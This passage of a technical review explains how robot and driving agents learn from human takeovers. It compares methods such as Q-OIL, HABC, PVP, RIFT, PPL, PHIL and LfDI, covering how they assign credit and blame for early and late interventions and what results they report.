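Q_task(s, a) → task reward + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The optimistic critic also includes the bonus, but takes its estimate of the future from the task critic:

Q_opt(s, a) → task reward + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the agent's own policy would choose next, and the arrow means that training moves the left side towards the right. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q_opt and also, with a small weight of about 0.1, to copy the person's actions. At step 10, B's action gets the bonus. At step 9, the optimistic critic takes the value of step 10 from the task critic, which doesn't include the bonus, so the drift gets none of the bonus.

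The paper illustrates the problem with an agent crossing a 20-by-20 grid while a program with imperfect judgement corrects it. With one critic, the bonus spreads to every square the agent has visited, and the agent gets stuck. With two critics, the values rise towards the goal and the agent reaches it.

The researchers also varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5 in simulated robot tasks, using the paper's own progress-based model as the supervisor. The success rate stayed stable across that range with two critics, but with only one critic it fell as the bonus grew. This is good evidence that the leak causes harm, since the two versions differed only in how the critics estimated the future.

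Tests with a person and a real two-armed robot compared Q-OIL with BC+RL, which is the same method without the bonus. Q-OIL put a bottle into a bag's side pocket in 50% of attempts, and BC+RL in none. Q-OIL poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for BC+RL. Training for the bag task needed 17 takeovers with Q-OIL and 36 with BC+RL. The tests were small, with only ten attempts per method for the coffee task.

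Separating the critics stops the bonus from rewarding the error but doesn't assign blame for it. The agent has to learn from the task reward that the steering at step 8 was wrong. Q-OIL therefore makes little use of when the person took over, which protects it from misleading timing but also discards any useful information the timing contains. Some of the bonus may still leak to the error, because a neural network tends to give similar values to similar situations and actions.

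### If a rescued run succeeds, who gets the credit?

Suppose B steers the car back into its lane and returns control at step 14. If the car then finishes safely, labelling the whole drive a success reinforces the steering error. If it crashes, labelling the whole drive a failure penalises B's good corrections.

A task critic like Q-OIL's has some protection against this, because it estimates the value of the drift at step 9 using the action the agent would take at step 10, not the one B took. If the agent would have carried on drifting, B's success shouldn't raise the value of the drift. A method that copies the final outcome onto every step would credit the drift with B's success.

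*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HABC, a method for training vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. HABC labels every step of an attempt with the final outcome unless a human took over, in which case only the agent's steps after the last takeover get that label.

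If B's car finishes safely, only the steps from 14 onwards count as successful driving. The steering error and the harmless steps before it get neither credit nor blame. The same would happen if A or C had taken over, so the rule is the same for early and late takeovers. The system still copies the person's actions, and in successful attempts it also uses them to learn how quickly the task should progress.

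#### From outcomes to weights

HABC uses the labels to train two estimates. One is p, the chance that the agent will succeed from a given state. The other is the number of steps it still needs, which the system learns only from successful attempts. At each step, it calculates how much the action improved these estimates:

- A_v is the change in the log odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)).
- A_e is the reduction in the expected number of remaining steps, minus the one step that the action took.

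It then combines them into a weight for copying the action:

weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p)A_v + pA_e)

The tanh function outputs values between -1 and 1, so the weight lies between 0 and 2. When success is uncertain, the weight depends mostly on whether the action improved the chance of success. When success is likely, it depends mostly on whether the action saved time. The agent's steps get these weights in successful attempts and a weight of zero in failed ones.

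#### Where the blame comes from

If the steps before a takeover have no label, the system has to learn about errors from attempts without a takeover. In each training round, the robot makes 100 attempts. The operator rescues about half of those that go wrong and lets the others fail, and every step in a failed attempt is labelled as failure. This is acceptable when the robot only drops a pencil, but it would be unsafe in driving lessons, where about half of the dangerous drives would end in a crash.

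Removing the rescued attempts also makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts would fail without help and the operator rescues 25 of them. The labels for the opening steps then come from 50 successes and 25 failures, which suggests a success rate of 67% instead of 50%. If the operator picks which failures to rescue at random, this has little effect on A_v, because the log odds are too high by the same amount at every step and the error cancels. It wouldn't cancel if operators rescued some kinds of failure more often than others.

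#### Results

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three tasks with a real two-armed robot. The tasks were putting a marker in a soft pouch and zipping it up, opening a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and putting three items in a pouch and pulling the drawstring. Each result comes from 50 attempts.

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
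| HABC, initial training | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| HABC, best result after more rounds | 92% | 88% | 38% |

HABC had the highest success rate of the five methods the researchers compared after the initial training. On the snack bag task, successes rose from 6 to 11, so chance could explain much of the improvement. The figures in the last row are not a fair comparison with the other methods, because they come from additional data and a version that also weighted the person's actions.

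None of these results isolates the effect of the labelling rule. The closest comparison is with a method that lacks the rule, but that method also uses a different critic and discards most of the robot's steps instead of weighting them. The argument for the rule is convincing, but we don't know how much of the improvement came from the rule. The rule depends on an accurate record of who was in control at each step.

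### Learning a value for the takeover itself

Some methods give values directly to actions at the moment of a takeover. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, build on their earlier method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). Whenever a person is in control, PVP compares two actions in the same state. It trains Q towards +1 for the person's action and towards -1 for the action that the agent had proposed. It then spreads these values to other steps without any reward:

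Q(s, a) → γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

This blames exactly the right action if the supervisor replaces the bad action before the car carries it out. A takeover at step 8 gives the steering error -1 and correct steering +1. But when B takes over at step 10, the car's proposed action at that step gets -1 and B's gets +1. The best action at step 10 is then worth 1, so the formula gives the drift at step 9 a value of 0.9 and the steering error 0.81. Q-OIL's two critics prevent the same kind of leak.

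The simulated driving tests in the paper wouldn't reveal this problem, because the supervisor was a program that checked each action before the car carried it out. The program took over if its own probability of choosing that action was below 0.05. People did take part in the tests on real robots, in which Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in 15 minutes each. The leak evidently didn't stop these robots from learning. The paper's version of the method also copies the person's actions, which may have limited the damage.

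*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses similar values to decide when a robot should ask for help. Its method, AIM, reverses the signs. An agent's action gets +1 if it differs too much from the person's, and the person's action gets -1, so a high value means a takeover is likely. AIM spreads the values with the same formula as PVP, but the highest value at the next step belongs to the worst action instead of the best.

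For B, the car's proposed action at step 10 gets 1, the drift at step 9 gets 0.9 and the steering error at step 8 gets 0.81. If the car asks for help whenever the value is above 0.8, it will ask at step 8, before making the error. But the harmless driving at step 7 gets 0.73, even if the car usually steers correctly afterwards, because the formula assumes the worst possible next action. This is more acceptable for a request for help than for a penalty, since a false alarm takes only some of the supervisor's time.

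In a driving simulator, AIM had a success rate of 82%, close to its expert's 84%. The rate fell to 57% without the formula that spreads the values, and to 61% when the researchers used the +1 and -1 labels as rewards instead of as values. Spreading the warning to earlier steps therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the experts were all programs and the paper gives no measure of random variation for this comparison.

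AIM also did better than HG-DAgger and PVP, which reached 61% and 62%. But Cai and colleagues limited each method to 2,000 steps of expert involvement, and for HG-DAgger and PVP they counted watching as involvement. AIM's expert didn't have to watch after the first two drives, so AIM could collect about 7,700 steps of driving, while the other two could collect only 2,000.

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine presented the navigation system LaND in 2020. According to Luo and colleagues, LaND trains a model to predict the states in which a person will halt the robot, then avoids those states. Such a model also learns the supervisor's timing. It would predict a halt near the lane edge if trained on A's takeovers, and when the car is already far out of its lane if trained on C's.

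## What does an agent learn when takeovers come early?

When supervisor A takes over at step 7, one step before the steering error, the recording contains only harmless driving, so any blame that training assigns is misplaced. Because the car never drifts, the agent also gets no examples of what to do in states 9 to 14.

If A takes over on every drive, the agent may learn to avoid harmless precursors, in this case lane edges. This does little harm on a wide road, but a car that always stays away from the edge may be unable to pass a parked van.

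The agent may also learn to avoid the task itself. Suppose the road narrows at step 5, so that any car on it runs close to the edge, and A always takes over there and then hands back control. The agent gets -1 at step 6 and a reward of 1 for arriving at step 17. With a discount of 0.9, driving on from step 4 is worth -0.9² + 0.9¹³, or about -0.56, while stopping at step 4 is worth 0, so the agent does better by never entering the narrow stretch. Driving on would be better only if the reward for arriving exceeded about 3.2.

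Finally, the agent may be unprepared for danger once the supervisor is gone. With A watching, 100 drives produce no crashes. If training hasn't removed the steering error, the car will still make that error on ten of every 100 drives when it drives alone. On those drives it reaches state 9, where a skilled driver could almost always save the car, but the agent has had no examples of a recovery to learn from.

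A falling number of takeovers can hide all of these problems. Gao and colleagues warn that fewer takeovers don't necessarily mean improvement if failures increase. Testing the agent without a supervisor shows whether it avoids the task, but may not show whether it can recover from errors, since few may occur during the test.

### Why avoiding takeovers leaves so much open

Pronovost and colleagues use geometry to explain why an agent can avoid takeovers without doing anything useful. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

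d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

If φ(s, a) is the probability that the supervisor takes over after action a in state s, the policy's takeover rate is

I(d) = the sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × φ(s, a)

The possible values of d form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has far more than three dimensions. The takeover rate is a weighted sum, so it changes at a constant rate in any direction across this solid. Its lowest value therefore lies at a corner, along an edge or across a whole flat side, all of which are called faces. Every policy on the lowest face has the same takeover rate, however well it does the task. For example, a careful driver, a parked car, and a car that drives carefully on half its trips and stays parked on the others all have a takeover rate of zero.

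The size of this face depends on which actions the supervisor stops. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids takeovers, and the face is a single point. If the supervisor stops only one action in one state, nearly every policy that avoids that action is on the face. Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face. The smaller this difference, the safer it is to train an agent only to avoid takeovers.

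They also work out which takeovers bring the agent closer to an expert's policy. For small changes to the policy, the penalty helps if

the sum over all s and a of φ(s, a) × (d_agent(s, a) − d_expert(s, a)) > 0

Takeovers move the agent towards skilled driving only if they fall mostly on things the agent does more often than the expert. Suppose a skilled driver also runs close to the edge in steps 5 to 7 of every drive. The agent and the expert then visit state 6 equally often, so A's takeovers there don't move the agent towards skilled driving. B's takeovers do help, because they fall on the drift, which the agent reaches on one drive in ten and the expert never reaches. If experts run close to the edge more often than the agent, A's takeovers push the agent away from skilled driving.

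### Landing, or staying off the ground

RIFT, the method from the same paper, chooses among these policies by charging the agent for departing from a starting policy, π₀. When the weight ω on this charge is very small, the result is nearly the same as giving the agent a reward of

log π₀(a | s)

for each action, while allowing only actions from which it can still avoid every takeover. If the starting policy would brake with probability 0.6 and accelerate with probability 0.1, braking earns -0.5 and accelerating -2.3. In the same setting, RLIF gives both actions a reward of zero. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that the best policy under RIFT's objective never has a higher takeover rate than the starting policy. RLIF has no such guarantee, because its preference for varied actions can increase takeovers if it has too much weight.

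They tested the argument with a simulated lunar lander. They first trained an expert lander with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the task's true reward. They plotted its flights by height and descent speed and marked the region it never entered. A simulated supervisor stopped the learner whenever it entered this region, meaning it was descending too fast near the ground.

Agents trained with either method learned to avoid being stopped. RLIF's agents kept the lander away from the ground, while RIFT's landed it. RLIF's behaviour also varied widely between training runs, as one would expect when many different policies satisfy the same objective.

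RIFT did less well when the supervisor watched only the lander's horizontal behaviour. Some of its landers crashed because the supervisor didn't stop them from descending too fast and the starting policy wasn't good enough to prevent it. The agent can learn from the starting policy what the task is, but it may keep any faults that never prompt a takeover.

### Random and repeated false alarms

A supervisor who takes over early will sometimes do so needlessly. Pronovost and colleagues simulated these takeovers by stopping some flights at random, in addition to the stops that the supervisor's normal rule required. The table gives the chance of a random stop during a flight as long as a typical successful one, and how often each method then landed when flying unsupervised.

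| Chance of a needless takeover per flight | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 99% |
| 0.4 | 58% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 38% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 59% | 61% |

RIFT still landed on 91% of flights after training in which 90% of good flights ended in a needless stop. When 99% ended that way, its advantage over RLIF disappeared. RLIF's results show no clear trend, and their margins of error range from 14 to 24 percentage points, so RLIF's apparent improvement when the rate of needless stops rose from 80% to 90% is probably noise.

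These results are less reassuring about foresight than they seem, because the random stops are equally likely after any harmless action. If a successful flight lasts 300 steps, a 0.9 chance of a needless stop per flight works out to about 0.008 per step. A harmless action therefore has an average penalty of about 0.008, compared with 1 for an action that the supervisor's rule forbids, and with enough data the agent can still easily tell them apart. The main harm is that each stop ends the flight, so the agent sees fewer landings. When the chance of a needless stop per flight is 0.99, only one in 100 otherwise successful flights reaches its end.

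Random stops average out over more recordings, but A's takeovers always happen in the same situation, so more recordings only reinforce the pattern.

In another of the paper's lander tests, which comes closer to this case, the researchers enlarged the forbidden region to cover part or all of the combinations of height and speed that the expert passed through. The supervisor therefore stopped the learner for flying as the expert did. RLIF again stayed in the air. RIFT learned to descend much more slowly than the expert or the starting policy, and some of its landers circled back to try again if their first attempt at landing failed.

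RIFT's lander therefore avoided harmless states but still managed the task because a slower approach was available. On a road with no way round the narrow stretch, RIFT might stop too. Suppose ω is 0.001, as it was for the lander, and the starting policy would drive on with probability 0.99 at every step. An agent that stops for good then gets a penalty of 0.001 × log 100, or about 0.005, for each step it stands still. With a discount of 0.9, this adds up to about 0.05, far less than the 0.81 penalty for the coming takeover. A larger ω would keep the car moving but also make the agent slower to give up the starting policy's real mistakes.

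### Predicting takeovers without carrying them back

Another way to limit over-avoidance is to reward the task and keep the takeover penalty out of the estimates of future reward. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, do this with WHIRL, a system for training a robot hand. A neural network learns to predict whether the operator will be in control at the next step. The policy then prefers actions for which

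predicted reward − α₁ × chance of the attempt ending − α₂ × chance of a takeover − α₃ × uncertainty

is high, where the α's are weights. The policy also learns from a critic, but the researchers deliberately keep the takeover prediction out of it, because the prediction reflects the operator's habits and not the cost of failing the task.

In A's recordings, this would penalize step 6, the step just before A takes control, but would not carry the penalty back to step 5. The agent would still learn to leave the lane edge before A reacts. It would have less reason to plan its whole route to avoid lane edges, and the task reward would give it a reason to keep driving.

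The hand grasped and placed objects and opened a drawer. In tests where the operator could only make an emergency stop, WHIRL succeeded in 85% to 100% of attempts across five tasks, compared with 60% to 83% for a version without the predictive model. The robot therefore hadn't learned to avoid the tasks. Near the end of training on the drawer task, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps with WHIRL and 11.3% without the model.

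Only one operator took part, and each method had a single training run per task. The operator followed a strict rule of taking over only when the hand was about to drop the object or leave its workspace, so takeovers came just before failure. A supervisor like A, who reacts to a harmless precursor, would be a harder test. The version compared with WHIRL lacks the whole predictive model, so the success rates don't show how much the takeover prediction contributed.

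### Teaching the correction in states the agent never reached

Neither RIFT nor WHIRL uses the supervisor's knowledge of what would have happened next. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) propose PPL, which applies the lesson from a takeover to the future states the supervisor feared. They also developed AIM, described earlier, in which a robot asks for help.

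PPL works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action. A simulator predicts where the agent will be over the next H steps if it keeps repeating that action, and shows this path to the supervisor.
2. If the path leads to trouble, the supervisor takes over and gives a correction.
3. The method stores the state at that moment and the first L predicted states. In each of them, it records that the supervisor's action is better than the agent's.
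4. It repeats the third step at every moment the supervisor is in control, then trains the policy on all the comparisons so far.

For a state s, the supervisor's action a⁺ and the agent's action a⁻, the preference loss is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, β is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to its own. With β at 0.1, as in the experiments, the loss is 0.69 when the two actions are equally likely and 0.59 when the supervisor's is nine times as likely. PPL adds an ordinary copying loss, −log π(a⁺ | s), for the states in which the supervisor actually drove.

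In the example drive, suppose a preview appears when the car proposes its steering error at step 8. The previewed path leaves the lane, so the supervisor takes over before the car carries out the error and steers 6 degrees towards the middle. With L at 4, the method teaches the car to prefer this correction to the error in state 8 and in the predicted states 9 to 12, even though the car never drifted.

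The preview would not have helped A at step 7, because it assumes the agent repeats its current action, and the car's steering was still correct then. In the experiments, the preview also refreshed only every ten steps, or once a second, so an error could begin between previews.

#### How far forward to send the correction

A correction that is right for state 8 may be wrong by state 12, where the car is further out of its lane and needs to steer harder. A small L leaves out many dangerous states, and a large L puts unsuitable corrections into them. Cai, Peng and Zhou prove that, if β is small enough, the gap between the supervisor's performance and the agent's grows no faster than

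√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

up to a constant factor. The term δ_dist measures how much the states the agent visits differ from those in the comparisons, and it falls as L increases. The term δ_pref measures how much the recorded corrections differ from what the supervisor would really do in the predicted states, and it rises with L. The last term, ε, is the error left after training. The formula can't give the best L in advance, because nobody knows the size of these terms for a new task. In the driving tests, success rose as L went from 2 to 4 and declined at longer settings.

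Choosing L resembles choosing a blame window, but L counts forwards from the takeover instead of backwards. If L is poorly chosen, the agent learns the wrong correction in a dangerous state, whereas a poor blame window can lead it to avoid a safe one.

#### Results with people and programs

Five university students supervised a car in a driving simulator, and a program supervised the same task in a separate test. For every method, the program took over whenever the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or was too slow. Each method trained for 10,000 steps, except PPL, which needed only 6,000 when the program supervised.

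| Method | Steps driven by people | Success, people supervising | Success, program supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% | 11% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% | 33% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 56% |
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 80% |

Expert Intervention Learning's poor driving results are consistent with early takeovers causing its blame window to mark harmless driving as bad. But the same pattern did not appear when a simulated robot arm wiped a table. Expert Intervention Learning succeeded in 53% of attempts at that task, and Intervention Weighted Regression, which has no blame window, succeeded in 51%. The driving results may therefore have another cause, such as poorly chosen settings.

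PPL did best on the robot tasks too. At wiping the table, it succeeded in 80% of attempts using 200 steps from the supervising program, while PVP succeeded in 58% using 2,300. On a harder task, placing a metal ring over a peg, PPL succeeded in 51% of attempts and PVP in 35%, but the two needed almost the same number of supervised steps.

To find out which part of PPL mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time in the driving task, with the program as supervisor:

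| Version of PPL | Success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Copying the supervisor only in states where it really drove | 42% |
| Copying its actions in the predicted states, with no comparison | 36% |
| Comparisons against a random action instead of the agent's | 38% |
| Preference loss without the copying loss | 4% |

Without the predicted states, success falls by about half. This indirectly supports the idea that early corrections alone leave an agent unprepared, since the researchers measured completed drives and not recoveries from danger. Copying the corrections into the predicted states without comparing them doesn't help. This makes sense, because copying treats 6 degrees as the right answer in state 12, whereas a comparison requires only that 6 degrees be better than the original error.

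PPL needs a reasonable forecast, but not a perfect one. Replacing the simulator with a simple formula for the car's motion, which assumed that all other traffic stood still, reduced success only from 81% to 78%. All the tests were in simulation, though, and the method assumes that the supervisor knows the best correction. The people in *Q-OIL* often gave corrections no better than the robot's own actions, and PPL would copy such a correction into several further states.

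### Recording the plan that the supervisor rejected

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to real robot arms. Policies in its system, PHIL (Proactive Human-in-the-Loop), plan 30 actions at a time, covering one and a half seconds, and replan every ten actions. The operator wears a headset that draws the gripper's planned path in the real workspace and shows whether the gripper will be open or closed.

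When a plan looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot carries it out. The policy keeps making plans in the background, and the headset keeps showing them. The operator hands back control once a plan looks acceptable. PHIL then pairs each rejected plan with the 30 actions the robot carried out from the same point, and leaves out the accepted plan. If a three-second takeover (60 actions) starts just as a new plan appears, it includes six plans. The operator accepts the last, so PHIL stores five pairs.

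For each pair, PHIL compares how well the policy predicts the two sequences. If ℓ is the policy's usual imitation loss, A⁺ the corrected sequence and A⁻ the rejected plan, the preference loss is

−log σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

Training makes the policy more likely to produce the correction than the rejected plan. The policy also continues to learn from its original demonstrations.

This gives the system evidence of an error that the car planned but never made. In the example drive, a preview at step 7 could show A that the car plans to steer wrongly at step 8. The recording would then pair the planned error with A's driving from the same state, and training would not need to blame the lane edge. But the pairs include only plans made during the takeover, so if the operator takes over between two plans, the one that caused alarm is left out. The next plan may arrive up to half a second later, when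 the operator has already begun the correction.

PHIL and PPL fill different gaps in the recording. PHIL stores the action the human feared, but compares it with the correction only in states the robot reached. PPL provides training examples for dangerous states, but the correction it uses there may be wrong.

#### Separating the timing from the training

Jiang and colleagues collected five attempts with corrections for each condition, then tested each policy 25 times per task. Averaged over four tasks and three amounts of initial training, PHIL succeeded in 70.3% of attempts and HG-DAgger in 44.0%. With a large pretrained policy, the averages over three of the tasks were 76.9% for PHIL and 57.8% for HG-DAgger. But PHIL learned from early takeovers made with the headset, while HG-DAgger learned from takeovers made without it, so these figures combine the effects of timing and training method.

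The researchers therefore tested each training method on each kind of recording. In the recordings called "late" below, the operator watched the robot without a preview and took over when an error had occurred or seemed likely, so some of these takeovers were probably early. The mixed recordings combine two attempts with the headset and three without.

| Training method | Takeovers | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
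|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger | early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL | late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| PHIL | early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| PHIL | mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

The tasks were picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each success adds four percentage points to a task's success rate, so small differences in a single task mean little.

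Early takeovers made almost no difference on average when the policy only copied the corrections, but they made a large difference when it also learned which plans the operator had rejected. The benefit therefore comes from combining early takeovers with a record of the rejected plans, and a team that adopts early takeovers alone may gain very little.

The most surprising results came from mixing the two kinds of recording, which helped HG-DAgger and hurt PHIL compared with using either kind alone. HG-DAgger's average came close to PHIL's best, while PHIL's success rate on three of the four tasks fell below the policy's rate before any corrections. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that the value of mixing depends on the training method. This is a serious concern for anyone using such a method outside a laboratory, since an ordinary supervisor is likely to take over sometimes early and sometimes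 late.

### Are early takeovers better to learn from?

Safety is the clearest reason to take over early. If an error can break the robot or injure someone, the supervisor should prevent it even if doing so makes the recording less useful.

Early takeovers may also provide better corrections, since late ones often begin with getting the robot out of trouble. Jiang and colleagues found strong evidence of this difference by counting the trained robots' needless recoveries, in which a robot acted as if it had to undo an error although nothing had gone wrong. In 120 successful attempts, policies trained with HG-DAgger on late takeovers made 214 needless recoveries, compared with 21 for those trained on early takeovers.

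This count covers only successful attempts and leaves out necessary recoveries, so a robot that never learned to recover would get an excellent score. HG-DAgger had the highest success rates with a mixture of early and late corrections, which suggests that some recovery training is useful. Spencer and colleagues' simulated car likewise learned less from a very eager supervisor than from a moderately eager one.

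Early takeovers also require the supervisor to predict failures. The people in *Q-OIL* had no preview of the robot's plans and tended to wait until its progress stalled. PPL and PHIL make prediction easier by showing a path, but the path may not reveal every problem. For example, PHIL's headset shows where the gripper will go but not whether the object will slip out of it. A supervisor may also reject a plan that would have worked, and neither method checks whether the predicted failure would have happened.

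When errors do little harm, researchers can let the robot make them and still collect an early correction. *WALL-SS* (2026), a paper on models that predict the results of a robot's actions, describes a procedure called rollback and replay. The system keeps a recording of the robot's mistake. The operator then returns the robot and the objects to roughly where they were just before the mistake, takes control, and shows what the robot should have done. The error and the correction start from nearly the same point, so the recordings give no reason to blame the earlier steps. The procedure suits a robot at a table, where someone can put the objects back, but not a car in traffic.

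## What does an agent learn when takeovers come late?

Supervisor C takes over at step 14, when the car is far out of its lane and there is one step left to save it. C's recording contains the steering error, but the corrections begin six steps later.

An agent that copies C's driving, as in HG-DAgger, learns the emergency swerve. It gets no examples of how to steer in state 8 or correct the drift in states 9 to 13. Driving alone, it still makes the steering error on one drive in ten, drifts for five steps and then swerves. A swerve in state 14 works only 30% of the time, even for a skilled driver, so the agent crashes on 7% of its drives, compared with 10% before training. If it had copied B's correction at step 10, which works 95% of the time, it would crash on 0.5%.

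Methods that learn from the timing of takeovers can mislabel steps where C did not take over. With a five-step window, Expert Intervention Learning labels C's steering error as good. If C supervises 100 drives, the error gets ten good labels and no bad ones, so more data from C makes the problem worse. RLIF never marks the error as good, but its penalty is weaker by the time it reaches that step.

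These delays arose naturally when Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car. Sometimes the person did not react in time. At other times they could see the car slowly making a mistake and may have waited to find out whether it would recover. Some took control too late to prevent a crash. The researchers expect delays to grow as the agent improves and its supervisor trusts it more.

### What late corrections cost

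Late corrections could make an agent more robust, because they show it unusual situations. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Humanoid, a simulated human-like body. It is too difficult for people to control, so the supervisor was a program that compared each of the agent's actions with its own and took over once the differences added up to a set threshold. Raising the threshold delayed the takeovers.

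Trained on three equally large sets of corrections, HG-DAgger scored 4165 with low delay, 3714 with average delay and 3343 with high delay. From low to high delay, the score fell by about 20% and early terminations roughly tripled. The same program made the corrections in all three sets, so the drop probably comes from where the corrections began, not from how skilful they were.

The loss may be temporary. Zhu and colleagues note that with more takeovers, every method they tried on this task could come close to the expert's performance. On their evidence, late takeovers mainly slow learning, which still matters when each takeover uses a person's time or risks a crash.

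### Asking the supervisor how late they were

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), extends Expert Intervention Learning. The error behind a late takeover can occur many steps earlier, but when the researchers marked every step in a 30-step window as bad, the results were poor. LfDI instead learns a separate cost for each action, so steps in the same window can get different amounts of blame.

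The method assumes that the supervisor takes over at step t when

c\*(s, a) summed over steps t − w to t > α

Here c\* is the supervisor's own judgement of how bad an action is, w is the length of the window, and α is the total error they tolerate. A distracted supervisor has a higher α than a watchful one, but a single serious error can exceed either threshold immediately.

Suppose the steering error has a penalty of 1 and each step of drift has a penalty of 0.5. The total penalty is 1.5 when B takes over and 3.5 when C does. B's threshold must then be between 1 and 1.5, and C's between 3 and 3.5.

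In practice nobody knows these costs, so the supervisor grades each takeover in hindsight:

| Grade | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown |
| 2 | a mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, a substantial slowdown, or a clear missed chance to finish the task |
| 3 | a critical state, in which the attempt will end unless someone acts immediately |
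| 4 | the agent has crashed, or the supervisor can no longer prevent the attempt from ending |

B's takeover gets a 2 because the crash would come seven steps later, and C's gets a 3. The scale has no grade for A's takeover, which came before any mistake.

#### Comparing stretches of driving

The grades serve as estimates of α. Training compares a stretch of driving that ended in a takeover with an equally long stretch that did not. It assumes that the takeover stretch has the higher total cost, but only if its supervisor was at least as tolerant as the other stretch's:

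cost of takeover stretch > its α ≥ the other stretch's α > cost of other stretch

This rule removes some of the false approval. C let the drift pass at a tolerance of 3, while B's takeover has a grade of 2, so the rule doesn't rank the drift that C allowed against the driving that B stopped.

If Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the total learned costs of two stretches, the model's probability that stretch i is worse is

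P(i worse than j) = e^Cᵢ / (e^Cᵢ + e^Cⱼ)

With totals of 3 and 1, this is 0.88. Training adjusts the costs to make the known answers more probable.

A further loss uses the states in which the supervisor drove. Training adds random noise ε to the supervisor's action a\* and teaches the model that the cost equals the size of the noise:

(c(s, a\* + ε) − |ε|)²

The supervisor's own action therefore costs about zero, and larger departures from it cost more. Finally, LfDI trains the policy π to minimise

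c(s, π(s))² + |π(s) − a\*|²

plus a small charge for large network weights. The first term applies in every state, while the second copies the supervisor where a recorded action exists. The agent therefore gets some guidance in states 8 to 13, where C gave no example.

The comparisons alone can't reliably locate the first error. Drift always follows the steering error in the example, so a model that assigns high cost only to the drift would rank the stretches just as well. Because the policy loss includes only the cost of the current action, and not of what it leads to, an agent trained with such a model would learn to correct the drift but could still make the steering error. The noise loss can help if an expert has driven through the same situation, since the error then differs from a recorded action. LfDI's training data include complete expert drives as well as takeovers.

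#### Results in traffic

People supervised three driving tasks in a two-dimensional traffic simulator. The car had to travel as far as possible along a four-lane highway in 500 steps, pass through a roundabout, or turn left across traffic at an intersection. A run ended if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway, terminated | Roundabout, terminated | Roundabout, completed | Intersection, terminated | Intersection, completed |
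|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Preference learning | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The preference-learning method used the same noise loss but learned its other costs from direct judgements of which of two stretches was better. It received at least as many judgements as LfDI had takeovers. LfDI's large lead over this method on the highway therefore suggests that a graded takeover can be more informative than a separate comparison.

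Expert Intervention Learning drove fastest on the highway and terminated every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that it treats driving that drew no takeover as good, so it rates driving too highly when takeovers are late. They had tried to prevent this by marking only the states outside a 30-step window as good. They report testing only two window lengths, 5 and 30 steps, so better settings might have avoided such a complete failure.

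LfDI's gains were smaller elsewhere. At the intersection, its termination rate was only about one standard deviation below HG-DAgger's, and it did not complete more turns than HG-DAgger. The researchers think that other cars, which sometimes crashed and blocked the road, limited what any method could achieve. The highway task also had over 2,200 takeovers, compared with about 800 for the roundabout and 1,000 for the intersection. On Humanoid, with only 150 late takeovers, LfDI scored 3863, preference learning 3739 and HG-DAgger 3344. The standard deviations were above 300, so these scores are only weak evidence that LfDI is better than preference learning.

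#### Which parts of LfDI matter

Zhu and colleagues changed parts of the method on the highway task:

| Version | Runs that terminated |
|---|---|
| Full LfDI | 0.34 |
| Five cost models instead of one | 0.28 |
| No extra drives without a supervisor | 0.50 |
| Inaccurate delay grades | 0.58 |
| No noise loss | 0.99 |

Only LfDI benefits from the extra drives, because they contain no corrections for HG-DAgger to copy. The fairest comparison is therefore 0.50 against 0.85, which is still a large difference.

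The noise loss and the comparisons work well only together. Nearly every run terminated without the noise loss. A separate method that used the noise loss without the comparisons had a termination rate of 0.84.

The inaccurate grades were target levels of tolerance that the researchers gave the supervisor and raised as the policy improved. The supervisor then reported how late each takeover had really been. Training on the targets instead of the reports raised the termination rate from 0.34 to 0.58. Even these rough grades beat the other methods, but a system that relies on careless grades would lose much of the benefit.

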